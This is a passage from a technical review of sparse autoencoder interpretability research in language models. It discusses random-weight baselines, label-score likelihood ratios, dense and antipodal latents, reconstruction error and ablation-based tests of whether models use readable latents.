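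No single baseline achieved all three of the headline scores. The probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing figure from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 latents active on average:

| SAE | Learned part of decoder direction | Explained variance | Probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Unrestricted | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
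| Soft-Frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | Up to 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-Frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | Up to 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-Frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | Up to 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen Decoder, uniform random directions | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen Decoder, directions drawn to match the activations' spread | 0 | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | Unrestricted | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

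### How random the closest baseline is

The Soft-Frozen Decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, but it has a lot of room to learn. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any unit vector at right angles to r. The square of 0.8 plus the square of 0.6 is 1, so the length stays right. Training can choose u freely. If it points u at a direction the model uses, the latent has a cosine of about 0.6 with that direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The permitted overlap is therefore about 29 times what chance would give.

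Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of their 73,728 random directions starts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given target. They take this as evidence that the baseline can't find meaningful directions. But the calculation only rules out a close match to an arbitrary target, and a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a concept's direction could still detect or edit that concept.

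As the limit tightens and the learned part shrinks from 0.60 to zero, the RAVEL score falls from 0.728 to 0.562, so successful editing does depend on learned directions. The probing score barely changes, and is slightly higher for the fully frozen decoder than for the soft-frozen one. Probing with a single latent is a weak test of the dictionary because, among tens of thousands of latents, one is likely to correlate with a broad concept such as sentiment whether or not its direction was learned.

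RAVEL has a different weakness in the other layers that the team tested, where scores stay close to what an edit that changes nothing would get. Such an edit scores about 0.5, the average of a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1. In layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained ones. On Llama, one Frozen Decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. When baselines match trained SAEs in these layers, it mostly shows that the test had little room to separate them.

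The label score depends only on the encoder, as Chanin showed by shuffling the decoder. Both decoder baselines leave the encoder free to learn, so a high label score from a frozen decoder is not very surprising. The Frozen Encoder is the better null for labels because its activity patterns come mostly from random weights. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7, though some of those latents had labels for fairly abstract concepts.

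Reconstruction is also worse when the randomness is complete. With the JumpReLU design, the Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder reached explained variances of 0.58 and 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. Across all the layers and designs in the three-seed comparison, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 tests of explained variance, 21 of 30 tests of probing and 20 of 30 tests of editing. With so few seeds, a non-significant result doesn't establish that two SAEs perform equally well.

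The baselines still support the team's main point that a good score on these benchmarks doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful directions. During ordinary training, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps and ended at 0.86, while most decoder directions had hardly moved from their random start. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder mainly learns to choose useful combinations from a large random dictionary, though they don't claim to have confirmed this. They describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and recommend comparing each score separately with its baseline.

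Other tasks can distinguish learned from random dictionaries more clearly. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE activity to match corresponding symbols across collections such as knowledge graphs and libraries of formal mathematics. A random encoder with the same number of latents (131,072), and nearly the same average number active, did worse than the trained SAE. The two encoders were not perfectly matched, though. The random encoder's median was only 50 active latents, against an average of over 120, and 11% of its latents were never active on the sample. This uneven activity may partly explain why it did worse.

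### Putting numbers on the likelihood ratio

These controls make it possible to estimate how much a good label score should raise one's confidence that a latent was learned. The Frozen Encoder supplies the denominator, since about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The share for the fully trained SAE isn't known, but its average score of 0.90 sets a limit. If a share s of latents scored above 0.7, and none could score above 1, the average can be at most

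s + 0.7(1 − s)

This reaches 0.90 only if s is at least two thirds. Ignoring sampling error, the likelihood ratio for a score above 0.7 is therefore between 0.67/0.30 and 1/0.30, or about 2.2 to 3.3. If we assume even prior odds that a latent has a learned activity pattern, a score above 0.7 raises the probability from 50% to between 69% and 77%.

If the Soft-Frozen Decoder is the null, the ratio is probably close to 1. Its average label score was 0.88 in the main comparison. If we assume that 93% of its latents and 95% of the trained SAE's scored above 0.7, the ratio would be 1.02, and a good score would be almost no evidence that the decoder directions were learned.

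The kind of label a latent gets can matter more than its score. The numbers in the next table, for 100 latents from a trained network and 100 from one with random weights, are invented to resemble the pattern that Heap and colleagues found with token entropy.

| Latents with good labels (assumed) | Trained | Random | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on a single token | 45 | 75 | 0.6 |
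| Active on many tokens | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| All | 85 | 80 | 1.06 |

Taken together, good labels barely distinguish a trained network from one with random weights. A good label that covers many tokens is strong evidence that the network is trained, but one that covers a single token is slight evidence that its weights are random.

### Why "not learned" differs from "not used"

All these ratios concern whether something was learned, but the question about labels was whether the model uses the latent. A random network can't stand in for a collection of unused latents. In the random Pythia model, later layers receive the direction for "tasks" and multiply it by their own weights. Removing that direction would change what they compute, so the network uses the latent in the sense defined earlier, even though it never learned to. Heap and colleagues similarly note that a random network still performs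 a basic computation on its input, which an SAE might describe faithfully.

In a trained network, a latent could have an excellent label and score far above any random baseline even though later layers don't use the information it tracks.

Random-weight controls show that latents can get a good average label score even when the network has learned no computation, so a good score alone doesn't show that a network uses its latents. The controls can't estimate how often unused latents in a trained network are readable. For that, researchers would have to sort the latents of one trained network into used and unused by their effect on later layers, then compare the labels of the two groups.

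### Controlling false discoveries among latents

Random controls can also help researchers choose individual latents. When researchers search a large dictionary for latents related to a concept, many will seem related by chance. If none of 32,768 latents were related to sentiment, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still flag about 1,600 of them.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each latent an artificial rival. The rival has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents, but the procedure that generates it never sees the sentiment labels. A regression then predicts sentiment from the real latents and the rivals together, and each latent gets the statistic

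W = |β| − |β̃|

where β is the weight on the latent and β̃ the weight on its rival. A latent that adds nothing to the prediction should beat its rival about as often as it loses. The number of strongly negative values of W therefore gives an estimate of how many of the strongly positive values are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method picks the lowest threshold τ for which

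(1 + number with W ≤ −τ) / (number with W ≥ τ) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this method to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using the 512 most active latents from one layer of Pythia-70M. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. Under the rule, at most 11 latents can have had values of −0.158 or lower. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false discoveries on average.

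Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about the task and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed associations, and a latent for court citations would be irrelevant to film reviews without being noise. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative values as signs of misleading latents, although some should occur by chance. The limit on false discoveries is only approximate here, because the method draws its comparison variables from a Gaussian distribution, while an SAE latent is often exactly zero.

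The larger limitation is that the regression predicts the sentiment people assigned to each review without using the model's output. A latent for the word "awful" in a Pythia model with random weights could pass the same test, because the word predicts a bad review whatever the network does with it.

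## Dense latents and latents nobody can label

A latent that nobody can label may still be important to the model's computation. Researchers have often treated such latents as noise from training, which is the opposite mistake to trusting every clear label. The formula for updating on readability also applies here, using the probabilities that a latent is unreadable. Suppose 85% of the latents a model uses have good labels, and so do 80% of those it doesn't use. The ratio for an unreadable latent is then 15/20, or 0.75, so failing to find a label lowers the odds that the model uses it by only a quarter.

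Most of the evidence on unreadable latents comes from dense ones, which are active on more than 10% of tokens.

### Why dense latents are hard to label

In a corpus of two million tokens, a latent active on 30% of them has 600,000 activations. The twenty strongest may not be representative of the rest. If the latent tracks something that varies within all text, such as the distance from the start of a sentence, the texts where it activates most strongly have no topic in common.

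The usual scoring tasks also work badly. Detection needs texts on which the latent is inactive. If activity were independent from token to token, this latent would be inactive throughout only about one 32-token text in 90,000. Real activity comes in runs, so such texts are more common than that, but they are not typical.

Average scores hide the problem because dense latents are few. Suppose a dictionary has 131,000 latents, with 80 active on each token, and 100 of them are each active on 20% of tokens. They make up less than 0.1% of the dictionary but, on average, a quarter of the latents active on a token. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore recommended in 2025 that researchers also report an average that weights each latent's score by how often it is active.

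### Training artefacts or real signals

The DeepMind team also tried to train dense latents away. A standard JumpReLU SAE pays a penalty proportional to the sum of its latents' activation densities, so it makes no difference whether a few latents are active very often or many are active rarely. The team added a term that grows with the square of each density. In outline,

penalty = λ Σ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

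where pᵢ is the density of latent i and p₀ sets the density above which the squared term dominates. With p₀ at 10%, one latent active on half of all tokens costs 3.0λ. Ten latents that are each active on 5% of tokens cost 0.75λ, although the standard penalty is 0.5λ in both cases.

On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the new penalty largely eliminated dense latents but made reconstruction slightly worse at the same sparsity. Unweighted auto-interpretability scores showed no clear pattern, but frequency-weighted scores tended to be better than with the standard penalty.

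By the same arithmetic, the scores could improve without any gain in understanding. If a dense latent represents a real signal, the penalty still rewards the SAE for splitting that latent into ten pieces, whether or not the pieces mean anything. A reader raised this objection in the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, and a team member replied that something like this was "pretty plausible". Smith and colleagues had already listed it among their doubts, and said they were unsure whether removing dense latents was the right goal at all.

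Chen and Batson argued the opposite in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). They examined the ten densest latents in a dictionary of 30 million, trained on a Claude Haiku model, and found plausible interpretations for six. Most of these concerned tokenization or grammar, such as commas, newlines, content words and places where a sentence could end. A dictionary this large could have split broad latents into narrow ones, and because dense latents remained, they suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. The sample is small, though, and Anthropic presents the note as preliminary.

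### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested the artefact theory. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then set the part of every activation in that subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on what was left. If dense latents were a by-product of training, they should have reappeared, but the new SAE learned almost none. As a control, the team removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, and dense latents appeared as usual. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

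The team matched the control on the number of latents but not on the variance removed, and dense directions probably carry more variance. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to attribute density to training alone. The number of dense latents also levelled off early in ordinary training and stayed there, so longer training would not have removed them.

The result shows that something in the activations produces dense latents, but not that later layers use it or that each dense latent is a separate unit. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, reported that the subspace of dense latents recurs across random seeds while the individual latents do not. A label for a single dense latent may therefore describe an arbitrary direction within a stable subspace.

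### Pairs that point in opposite directions

Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs, which are two latents with nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compare latent i with every other latent j and take the largest product of two cosine similarities:

sᵢ = maxⱼ [cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)]

Here e is a latent's encoder direction and d is its decoder direction. If two latents' encoder directions have a cosine of −0.95 and their decoder directions have a cosine of −0.98, the score is 0.93. Two near-duplicates would also score highly, but the team found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and denser latents also tended to score higher in GPT-2 and in other layers of Gemma.

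Pairs arise because a latent's value can't be negative. If a model stores a quantity that can vary in both directions along a line, an SAE needs one latent for each direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that for data on a single line, minimizing the L1 loss never requires more than two latents, even if some of the data form a distant cluster.

When the penalty is weak, the best constant for the SAE to add is the median of the data. If the data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, setting the constant to the minimum lets one latent cover everything, with activations totaling 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 9 = 15. Setting it to the median, 3, requires two latents, one for each side, but their activations total only 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 7 = 11. If more than half the data sit at the minimum, the median equals the minimum and one latent is enough. Since no more than half the data can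 lie on either side of a median, neither latent in a pair should be active more than half the time, which fits the range of 10% to 50% that researchers observe.

The SAE therefore uses the pair to represent one signed quantity, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes allowing negative values so that a single latent can represent it. An explainer that sees only one of the two latents can describe only the positive or negative side of that quantity. However, opposite directions can also represent two separate features. In a toy model with known features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found pairs of features stored in opposite directions, for which the SAE learned a single latent. That latent was always active on one feature and never on the other, although its direction matched both almost perfectly apart from the sign.

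The Anthropic note found no antipodal pairs among its ten latents. This doesn't contradict the result for SAEs, because those latents came from a transcoder.

### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents of Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes, each with an automatic test.

| Class | Test |
|---|---|
| Position | The activation's projection onto the decoder direction has a rank correlation above 0.4, positive or negative, with the distance from the last period, the last newline or the start of the text |
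| Context-binding | When steering changes what the model writes about, the change goes the intended way more than 75% of the time |
| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction's length lies in the ten directions that affect output scores least |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts the latent's activity with an AUROC above 0.75 |
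| Principal-component | The decoder direction has a cosine above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance |

Position latents are an example of unreadable latents that have a simple description. The team measured correlations over 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Latents that track position within sentences and paragraphs were prominent before layer 10, and those that track distance from the start of the text appeared throughout the model. One paragraph latent was unaffected by newlines that the team inserted for formatting, so it seems to follow real paragraph breaks. Predicting a period requires information about how far into the sentence the text is, so later layers plausibly use these latents, but correlations can't confirm that they do.

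Meaningful-word latents are most common in the early layers. In one pair from layer 2, one latent activates on content-rich words and the other on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in".

Alphabet latents are hard to label for a different reason. They concern the next token rather than the text so far. In layer 25 the team found 114 of them, and 21 were dense, about a fifth of that layer's dense latents. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 output tokens it promotes most begin with R. A label based on activating texts would probably miss this, but the list of promoted tokens makes it obvious. Only a final normalisation and the output matrix come after this layer, so the list is close to the latent's actual effect.

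### Latents that control the model's confidence

Neither the texts that activate nullspace latents nor the tokens they promote help people label them. The output matrix turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token, and these latents write mostly to directions that have almost no effect on the scores. In layer 25, only 0.4% of latents pass the nullspace test, but three quarters of those are dense, and they make up 40% of the layer's dense latents. The tokens they promote are mostly fragments that rarely appeared in the model's training data.

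A direction that the output matrix ignores can still affect the output through normalisation. Just before computing the scores, Gemma divides the activation by its overall size, so adding length in an ignored direction shrinks all the scores and makes the model less certain. Suppose there are two candidate tokens whose scores differ by 4, so the model gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 98%. Adding an ignored component as long as the rest of the activation increases the divisor by a factor of √2, which reduces the difference to 2.83 and the probability to 94%.

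Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing the activation's component along a latent's decoder direction with a constant. They measured how much this changed the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the model is less certain, and used 50 random latents for comparison. Some nullspace latents had a much larger effect than the random ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest. Removing the direction it shares with its opposite, latent 13748, lowered the entropy. The effect shrank substantially when they repeated the ablation with the divisor frozen at its original value, so most of it passes through the normalisation step, as the theory predicts.

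This is good evidence that the model uses a signal that people reading the texts that most activate it would probably dismiss as noise. The evidence doesn't cover all nullspace latents, since ablating some others barely changed the entropy. The team suggests these may track other internal signals.

### A latent whose meaning changes with the text

Context-binding latents are the hardest case for the idea that every latent has a label. They are active over long runs of tokens in the middle layers. They look easy to interpret within one text, but the subject they are active on can change from one text to another. Latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12, for example, form an antipodal pair. In one text, 7541 is active on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 is active on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference.

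The team asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to label latent 7541 from five examples at a time. When all five came from the same text, the labels were precise but different each time: a series of novels, the band Greta Van Fleet, childhood trauma, totalitarian ideologies. When they came from different texts, the labels were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

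To find out what these latents do, Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the opening of a web text, at least 400 tokens long, and had it continue the text in three ways. They left one continuation unsteered. For each of the other two, they removed the pair's shared direction from the activation and then added one latent's direction at twice that latent's level of activity in the text. Gemini judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages that had activated the first latent or the second, or marked it as unclear. When the verdict changed, it changed in the direction of steering 81.5% of the time for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% of the time for one of the pairs in layer 12. If the direction of steering had made no difference, both figures would have been about 50%.

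The team then had the judge compare the continuations with activating passages from other texts. The table shows the share of "unclear" verdicts for four of the eleven pairs with the best steering results.

| Layer | Pair | Passages from the same text | Passages from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7541, 2009 | 4.3% | 71.1% |
| 13 | 12613, 7655 | 2.8% | 53.1% |
| 14 | 11575, 2411 | 4.7% | 79.8% |
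| 16 | 2889, 8811 | 2.4% | 66.5% |

Across all eleven pairs, the share was 2% to 5% for the same text and 53% to 80% for other texts. The team interprets these latents as working like a register, a slot that holds whichever topic is currently active. On this view, the latent consistently brings back the topic it marked earlier in the text, but any label that names a topic is wrong almost everywhere else.

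Some of the gap in the table would appear anyway, because a continuation of a text about a casino resembles other passages from that text more than it resembles passages about healthcare. The steering results are stronger evidence, because both candidate topics come from the same text and the outcome depends on which latent the team added, though the eleven pairs are the ones where steering worked best. Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out that each latent has one fixed but very abstract meaning, and they don't claim to have found the mechanism that would read such a register.

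### How much of the density the classes explain

The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents. Almost all the analysis uses one model, with one dictionary size and sparsity level per layer. The team chose the cut-offs to illustrate the classes, and some latents pass two tests. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of several sparse signals. Others may be mixtures of real dense signals, because there are many ways to divide a subspace among latents that are so often active together.

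The tests also differ in what they can establish. Only the context-binding test changes the model's activations, though there is ablation evidence for some latents in the nullspace class. The position and meaningful-word tests show what a latent correlates with. The principal-component test is purely geometric, and the team could not readily interpret the latents that passed it.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why latents along the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, may be so hard to interpret. Many language models produce extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along that direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct activity along this direction with one aligned latent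 or with several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel. Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned latents "tiles".

Suppose two tiles have the directions (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), where the first coordinate lies along the main direction. When both have a value of 10, they add up to (5.6, 0). If a researcher removes the first tile, the second leaves (2.8, −9.6), and the −9.6 is a large error that was never in the model's activations.

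Tiles made up about 1% of the latents in use, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in a second training run. Tiles dominated the list of latents whose removal did the most damage in GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and three Pythia models. Of the top 50 latents on that list, between 43 and 48 on average had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 for a random 50. Delisle and Tan reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models they tested by removing only the part of a top latent that lay outside the main direction. So an unreadable latent can have a large ablation effect because of how the SAE divided up a direction, rather than because it is a unit of the model's computation.

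These results partly support both positions in the dispute. The main direction is a real property of the model, but many of the latents that rebuild it are products of training. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Delisle and Tan sorted latents by direction, not density, so the tiles aren't all dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tiles are active almost only on the first token. Gemma 2 2B, the source of the six classes, is one of the two models in which the main direction dominates least, so a survey of dense latents might look quite different in other models. Gemma's dictionary had two closely aligned latents that recurred in every run, which fits the antipodal pair that Sun and colleagues found.

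### What the dictionary leaves out

Some of a model's activity has no latent to label because the SAE fails to reconstruct it. The usual measure, the share of total variance explained, understates how much. In GPT-2, 97% of the variance lies along the main direction, which the SAE rebuilds almost perfectly. An SAE that explains 99.6% of the total therefore leaves about 14% of the other 3% unexplained. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan report that 99.96% of the total is explained, but 33% of the variance outside the main direction is not. Across their SAEs with 64 active latents, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

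A larger dictionary won't necessarily recover the missing part. Dorrell shows that no extra latent can lower the loss once every remaining error is shorter than λ/2, the cutoff below which the L1 penalty sets a coordinate to zero.

Part of the reconstruction error is due to limited capacity. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on text from a single domain and found that they explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs at every sparsity level, and preserved more of the model's ability to predict text. Some of the error may also arise because part of what a model represents isn't a sum of sparse directions. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites an argument that the evidence supports only a weak form of the superposition hypothesis, in which some features are linear and others are not. According to Delisle and Tan's summary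 of work by Engels and colleagues, a linear function of the activations can predict much of the error, so it isn't pure noise.

Cunningham and colleagues' substitution test suggested that the model relies on at least some of what the reconstruction leaves out. Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training and restored it afterwards, leaving the SAE free to represent everything else. At the same sparsity, this reduced the damage from substituting the reconstruction by up to 44%. Some of that damage may come from errors the SAE adds, so it doesn't measure the missing signal alone.

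The part of the activations that reconstructions miss can also matter more on unfamiliar text. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, using either the original activations or Gemma Scope's reconstructions. The classifiers trained on reconstructions scored 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

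In one case Anthropic studied, the part of the computation that the dictionary misses seems to drive a decision. Its researchers were tracing why a Claude Haiku model refused a request that spelled out the letters of "bomb" and asked how to make one. Their method links labelled latents into a graph and adds "error nodes" for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The graph contained latents for bombs, harmful requests and refusals, but none that seemed specific to making a bomb. This suggested that the word "make" was not the cause, and the model still refused when the researchers replaced it with "detect", which made the question harmless. But when they traced the early harmful-request latents back to their causes, they found mostly error nodes, so the reason for the refusal lay largely in computation that had no latents.

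## Experiments that remove or replace a latent's contribution

The most direct test of whether a model uses a latent is to change the latent's contribution and measure how the output changes. The result depends on how researchers change the contribution and which inputs they test.

### Removing, averaging and patching

Suppose a latent has the value z on some token and a decoder direction d. The three standard interventions all move the activation x along that direction:

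new activation = x + (new value − z)d

This formula leaves in place whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so reconstruction error doesn't affect the result. In zero-ablation, the new value is 0. In mean-ablation, it is the latent's average over a reference set of texts. In patching, it is the latent's value on another text, such as the same sentence with a different name. For a rare latent, zero-ablation and mean-ablation are nearly the same because the latent's average is close to zero. For a dense latent, zero may be an unusual value, and mean-ablation disturbs the model less.

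Running the model again for each of 100,000 latents is slow. A single backward pass gives the slope of the output in every direction at once, and so an estimate for every latent:

estimated change = (new value − z) × slope of the output along d

For example, suppose the score of the correct answer depends on the latent's value z as 4z − z²/2, and z = 2. The slope at that point is 4 − z = 2.

| Intervention | New value | Actual change | Gradient estimate |
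|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| Mean-ablation | 1.5 | −1.125 | −1 |
| Patching | 3 | +1.5 | +2 |

The estimate has the right sign each time and is closest for the smallest edit. If the latent's value were 4, however, the slope would be zero, so the estimated change would also be zero, even though removing the latent would lower the score by 8.

### Latents that track a grammar without controlling it

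In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) worked with artificial languages, so they knew the rules behind every text. They trained two-layer transformers on matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and a simple fragment of English. Over 99% of the strings the models generated were valid. They then trained SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of the first layer.

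The TopK SAEs had latents that corresponded closely to grammatical properties and would get good labels. In the bracket language, one latent was active only above a certain nesting depth. In the arithmetic language, a latent was active exactly when one more expression would complete the string. The English SAEs had a latent for each part of speech.

Menon and colleagues tested the arithmetic latent by fixing it at its largest observed magnitude, at the negative of that magnitude, and at zero. If the model used this latent to decide when to stop, at least one of these settings should have made it stop too early or too late. The paper lists four unfinished strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model produced the required number at every setting. The team also varied the adjective latent across the same range. Only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar, but neither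 the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences visibly changed. Latents for other parts of speech gave similar results. The team concludes that such latents "rarely" affect the output, though the main text gives no count.

The arithmetic model finishes its strings correctly, so it must keep track of how many expressions remain. Later computation may get that number from other latents, or from several at once, so changing one makes no difference. The experiment therefore shows that a latent can be interpretable without its value affecting the output, but these models are far too small to show how common this is in language models.

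The team also tried adding a causal term to the SAE's loss. For each token, they found the token in the same string with the most similar latent values, and mixed the two sets of values, l₁ and l₂, in a random proportion λ. If g(l) is the model's output for latent values l, the term penalises the difference between these two quantities:

g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)

With this term, raising the adjective latent made nouns more likely, as the label would predict. Latents for verbs and adverbs also had predictable effects. However, the sentences became ungrammatical once the mix of words shifted noticeably. The method found no such latents for the other parts of speech, or in the bracket and arithmetic languages.

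Menon and colleagues explain that the term rewards latents whose effect on the output is linear. Adjectives, verbs and adverbs suit it because the same words can follow them wherever they occur, so the model doesn't need attention to work out which words can follow. A latent with no effect would also satisfy the equation, so the term doesn't directly penalise unused latents. Menon and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

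### Association scores and measured effects

A latent can predict the output perfectly and still have no effect on it. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are always equal, and later layers read only the second. The first coordinate is a perfect predictor, but changing it doesn't change the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives this example and proves a more general result. Observations on natural text can show how the output varies only along directions in which the activations themselves vary. If an edit moves the activation in any other direction, no score computed from those activations and outputs alone can determine the size or even the sign of its effect. The same limit applies to a label written from activating texts, because it is also based on observation.

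The team measured the gap in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language or adding two numbers, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer in standard deviations within each task. They then ranked latents by their association with that probability in several ways, including:

- the correlation between the latent's average activity and the answer's probability
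- a probe coefficient, which is the slope of a regression on the latent's direction at the final token
- FDFI, a more elaborate importance score that accounts for dependence between latents.

For comparison, they also chose latents by a gradient estimate of zero-ablation's effect. They used each method to choose up to ten latents per task, with separate data for FDFI, then removed each set together on prompts not used to choose them. The table gives the average size of the effect. The figures for FDFI and correlation come from subtracting the differences the paper reports.

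| Model | Gradient estimate | FDFI | Correlation | Probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.17 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | Below 0.01 |

The gradient method selects latents with large effects, so some of its lead is expected. Removing the latents with the strongest correlations or probe coefficients had little effect, which is more informative. The evidence against FDFI is weaker. The gradient method beat it in 23 of 28 combinations of model and task, but the interval for the average difference includes zero, and FDFI did better on Gemma 2 2B.

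For single latents, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of ablations that changed the output, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe seems worse than chance because it uses only the final token and predicts no change when a latent is inactive there, which the paper counts as an error. A version that averages over tokens predicts no change far less often, but its sign still differed from the gradient estimate's for 16% to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the kind of average.

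In the paper's worked example, Gemma 2 9B names a country's language. Of the 39 latents selected for this task, latent 102779 ranks first by FDFI and latent 99439 ranks 23rd.

| Prompt and correct answer | Unedited | Without 102779 | Without 99439 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In Turkey, people commonly speak" (Turkish) | 34.9% | 35.3% | 40.3% |
| "Most people in Lebanon speak" (Arabic) | 44.8% | 44.8% | 46.2% |
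| "Italy's most widely spoken language is" (Italian) | 62.2% | 62.1% | 62.9% |

On the prompt about Turkey, removing the top-ranked latent changed the activations four times as much as removing the other, but hardly affected the answer. Removing latent 99439 made the correct answer more likely, so on these prompts that latent makes the correct answer less likely. The team chose this example after seeing the aggregate results, using a rule that required the gradient method to outperform FDFI, and no other case qualified. The example is a good illustration but doesn't show how often this happens.

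None of these comparisons sorts latents by how well their labels fit, so they don't show what share of the unused latents in a trained model are readable. The random-weight controls couldn't show this either.

### Matched latents that never fire

Some researchers identify a latent by its decoder direction instead of its activating texts, and count a known concept as recovered if the latent's direction is close to the concept's. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a small preprint from July 2026 by a single researcher, tested this practice on a toy model that represents 22 known features in eight dimensions. It matched each feature to the latent with the closest direction. In a deliberately degraded TopK SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) were never active when their feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 (9%) in a well-trained SAE.

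The preprint calls these latents causally inert because they never fire when the concept they were matched to is present, and removing a latent that is already at zero changes nothing. Menon and colleagues appear to have found a different problem, in which a latent is active but has no effect on later layers.

The 77% figure also needs a correction. The abstract describes it as a share of features that passed the usual recovery test, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but the main text names only one of the 17 inert features as having passed. In a more tightly controlled rerun, 18 of the 22 features passed in the degraded SAE, and 3 of those 18 (17%) were inert. The well-trained SAE again had 2 inert latents out of 22.

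A small test on GPT-2 used 83 concepts and a looser threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and the matched latent was inert for one of them (14%). With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from below 1% to 58%.

Someone who labelled these latents from their activating texts would not have named them after concepts on which they never fire. The result is therefore more a warning about matching by direction than about readable labels. The preprint's specificity measurements are more relevant to labels. In the well-trained toy SAE, removing the median matched latent moved its own feature's output 134 times as much as the average output of the other features. For the seven matches in GPT-2, the median ratio was only 1.6 (interval 0.05 to 5.3), so removing a latent matched to a concept affected words for that concept only slightly more than words for unrelated concepts.

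### Cases where readable latents had the expected effect

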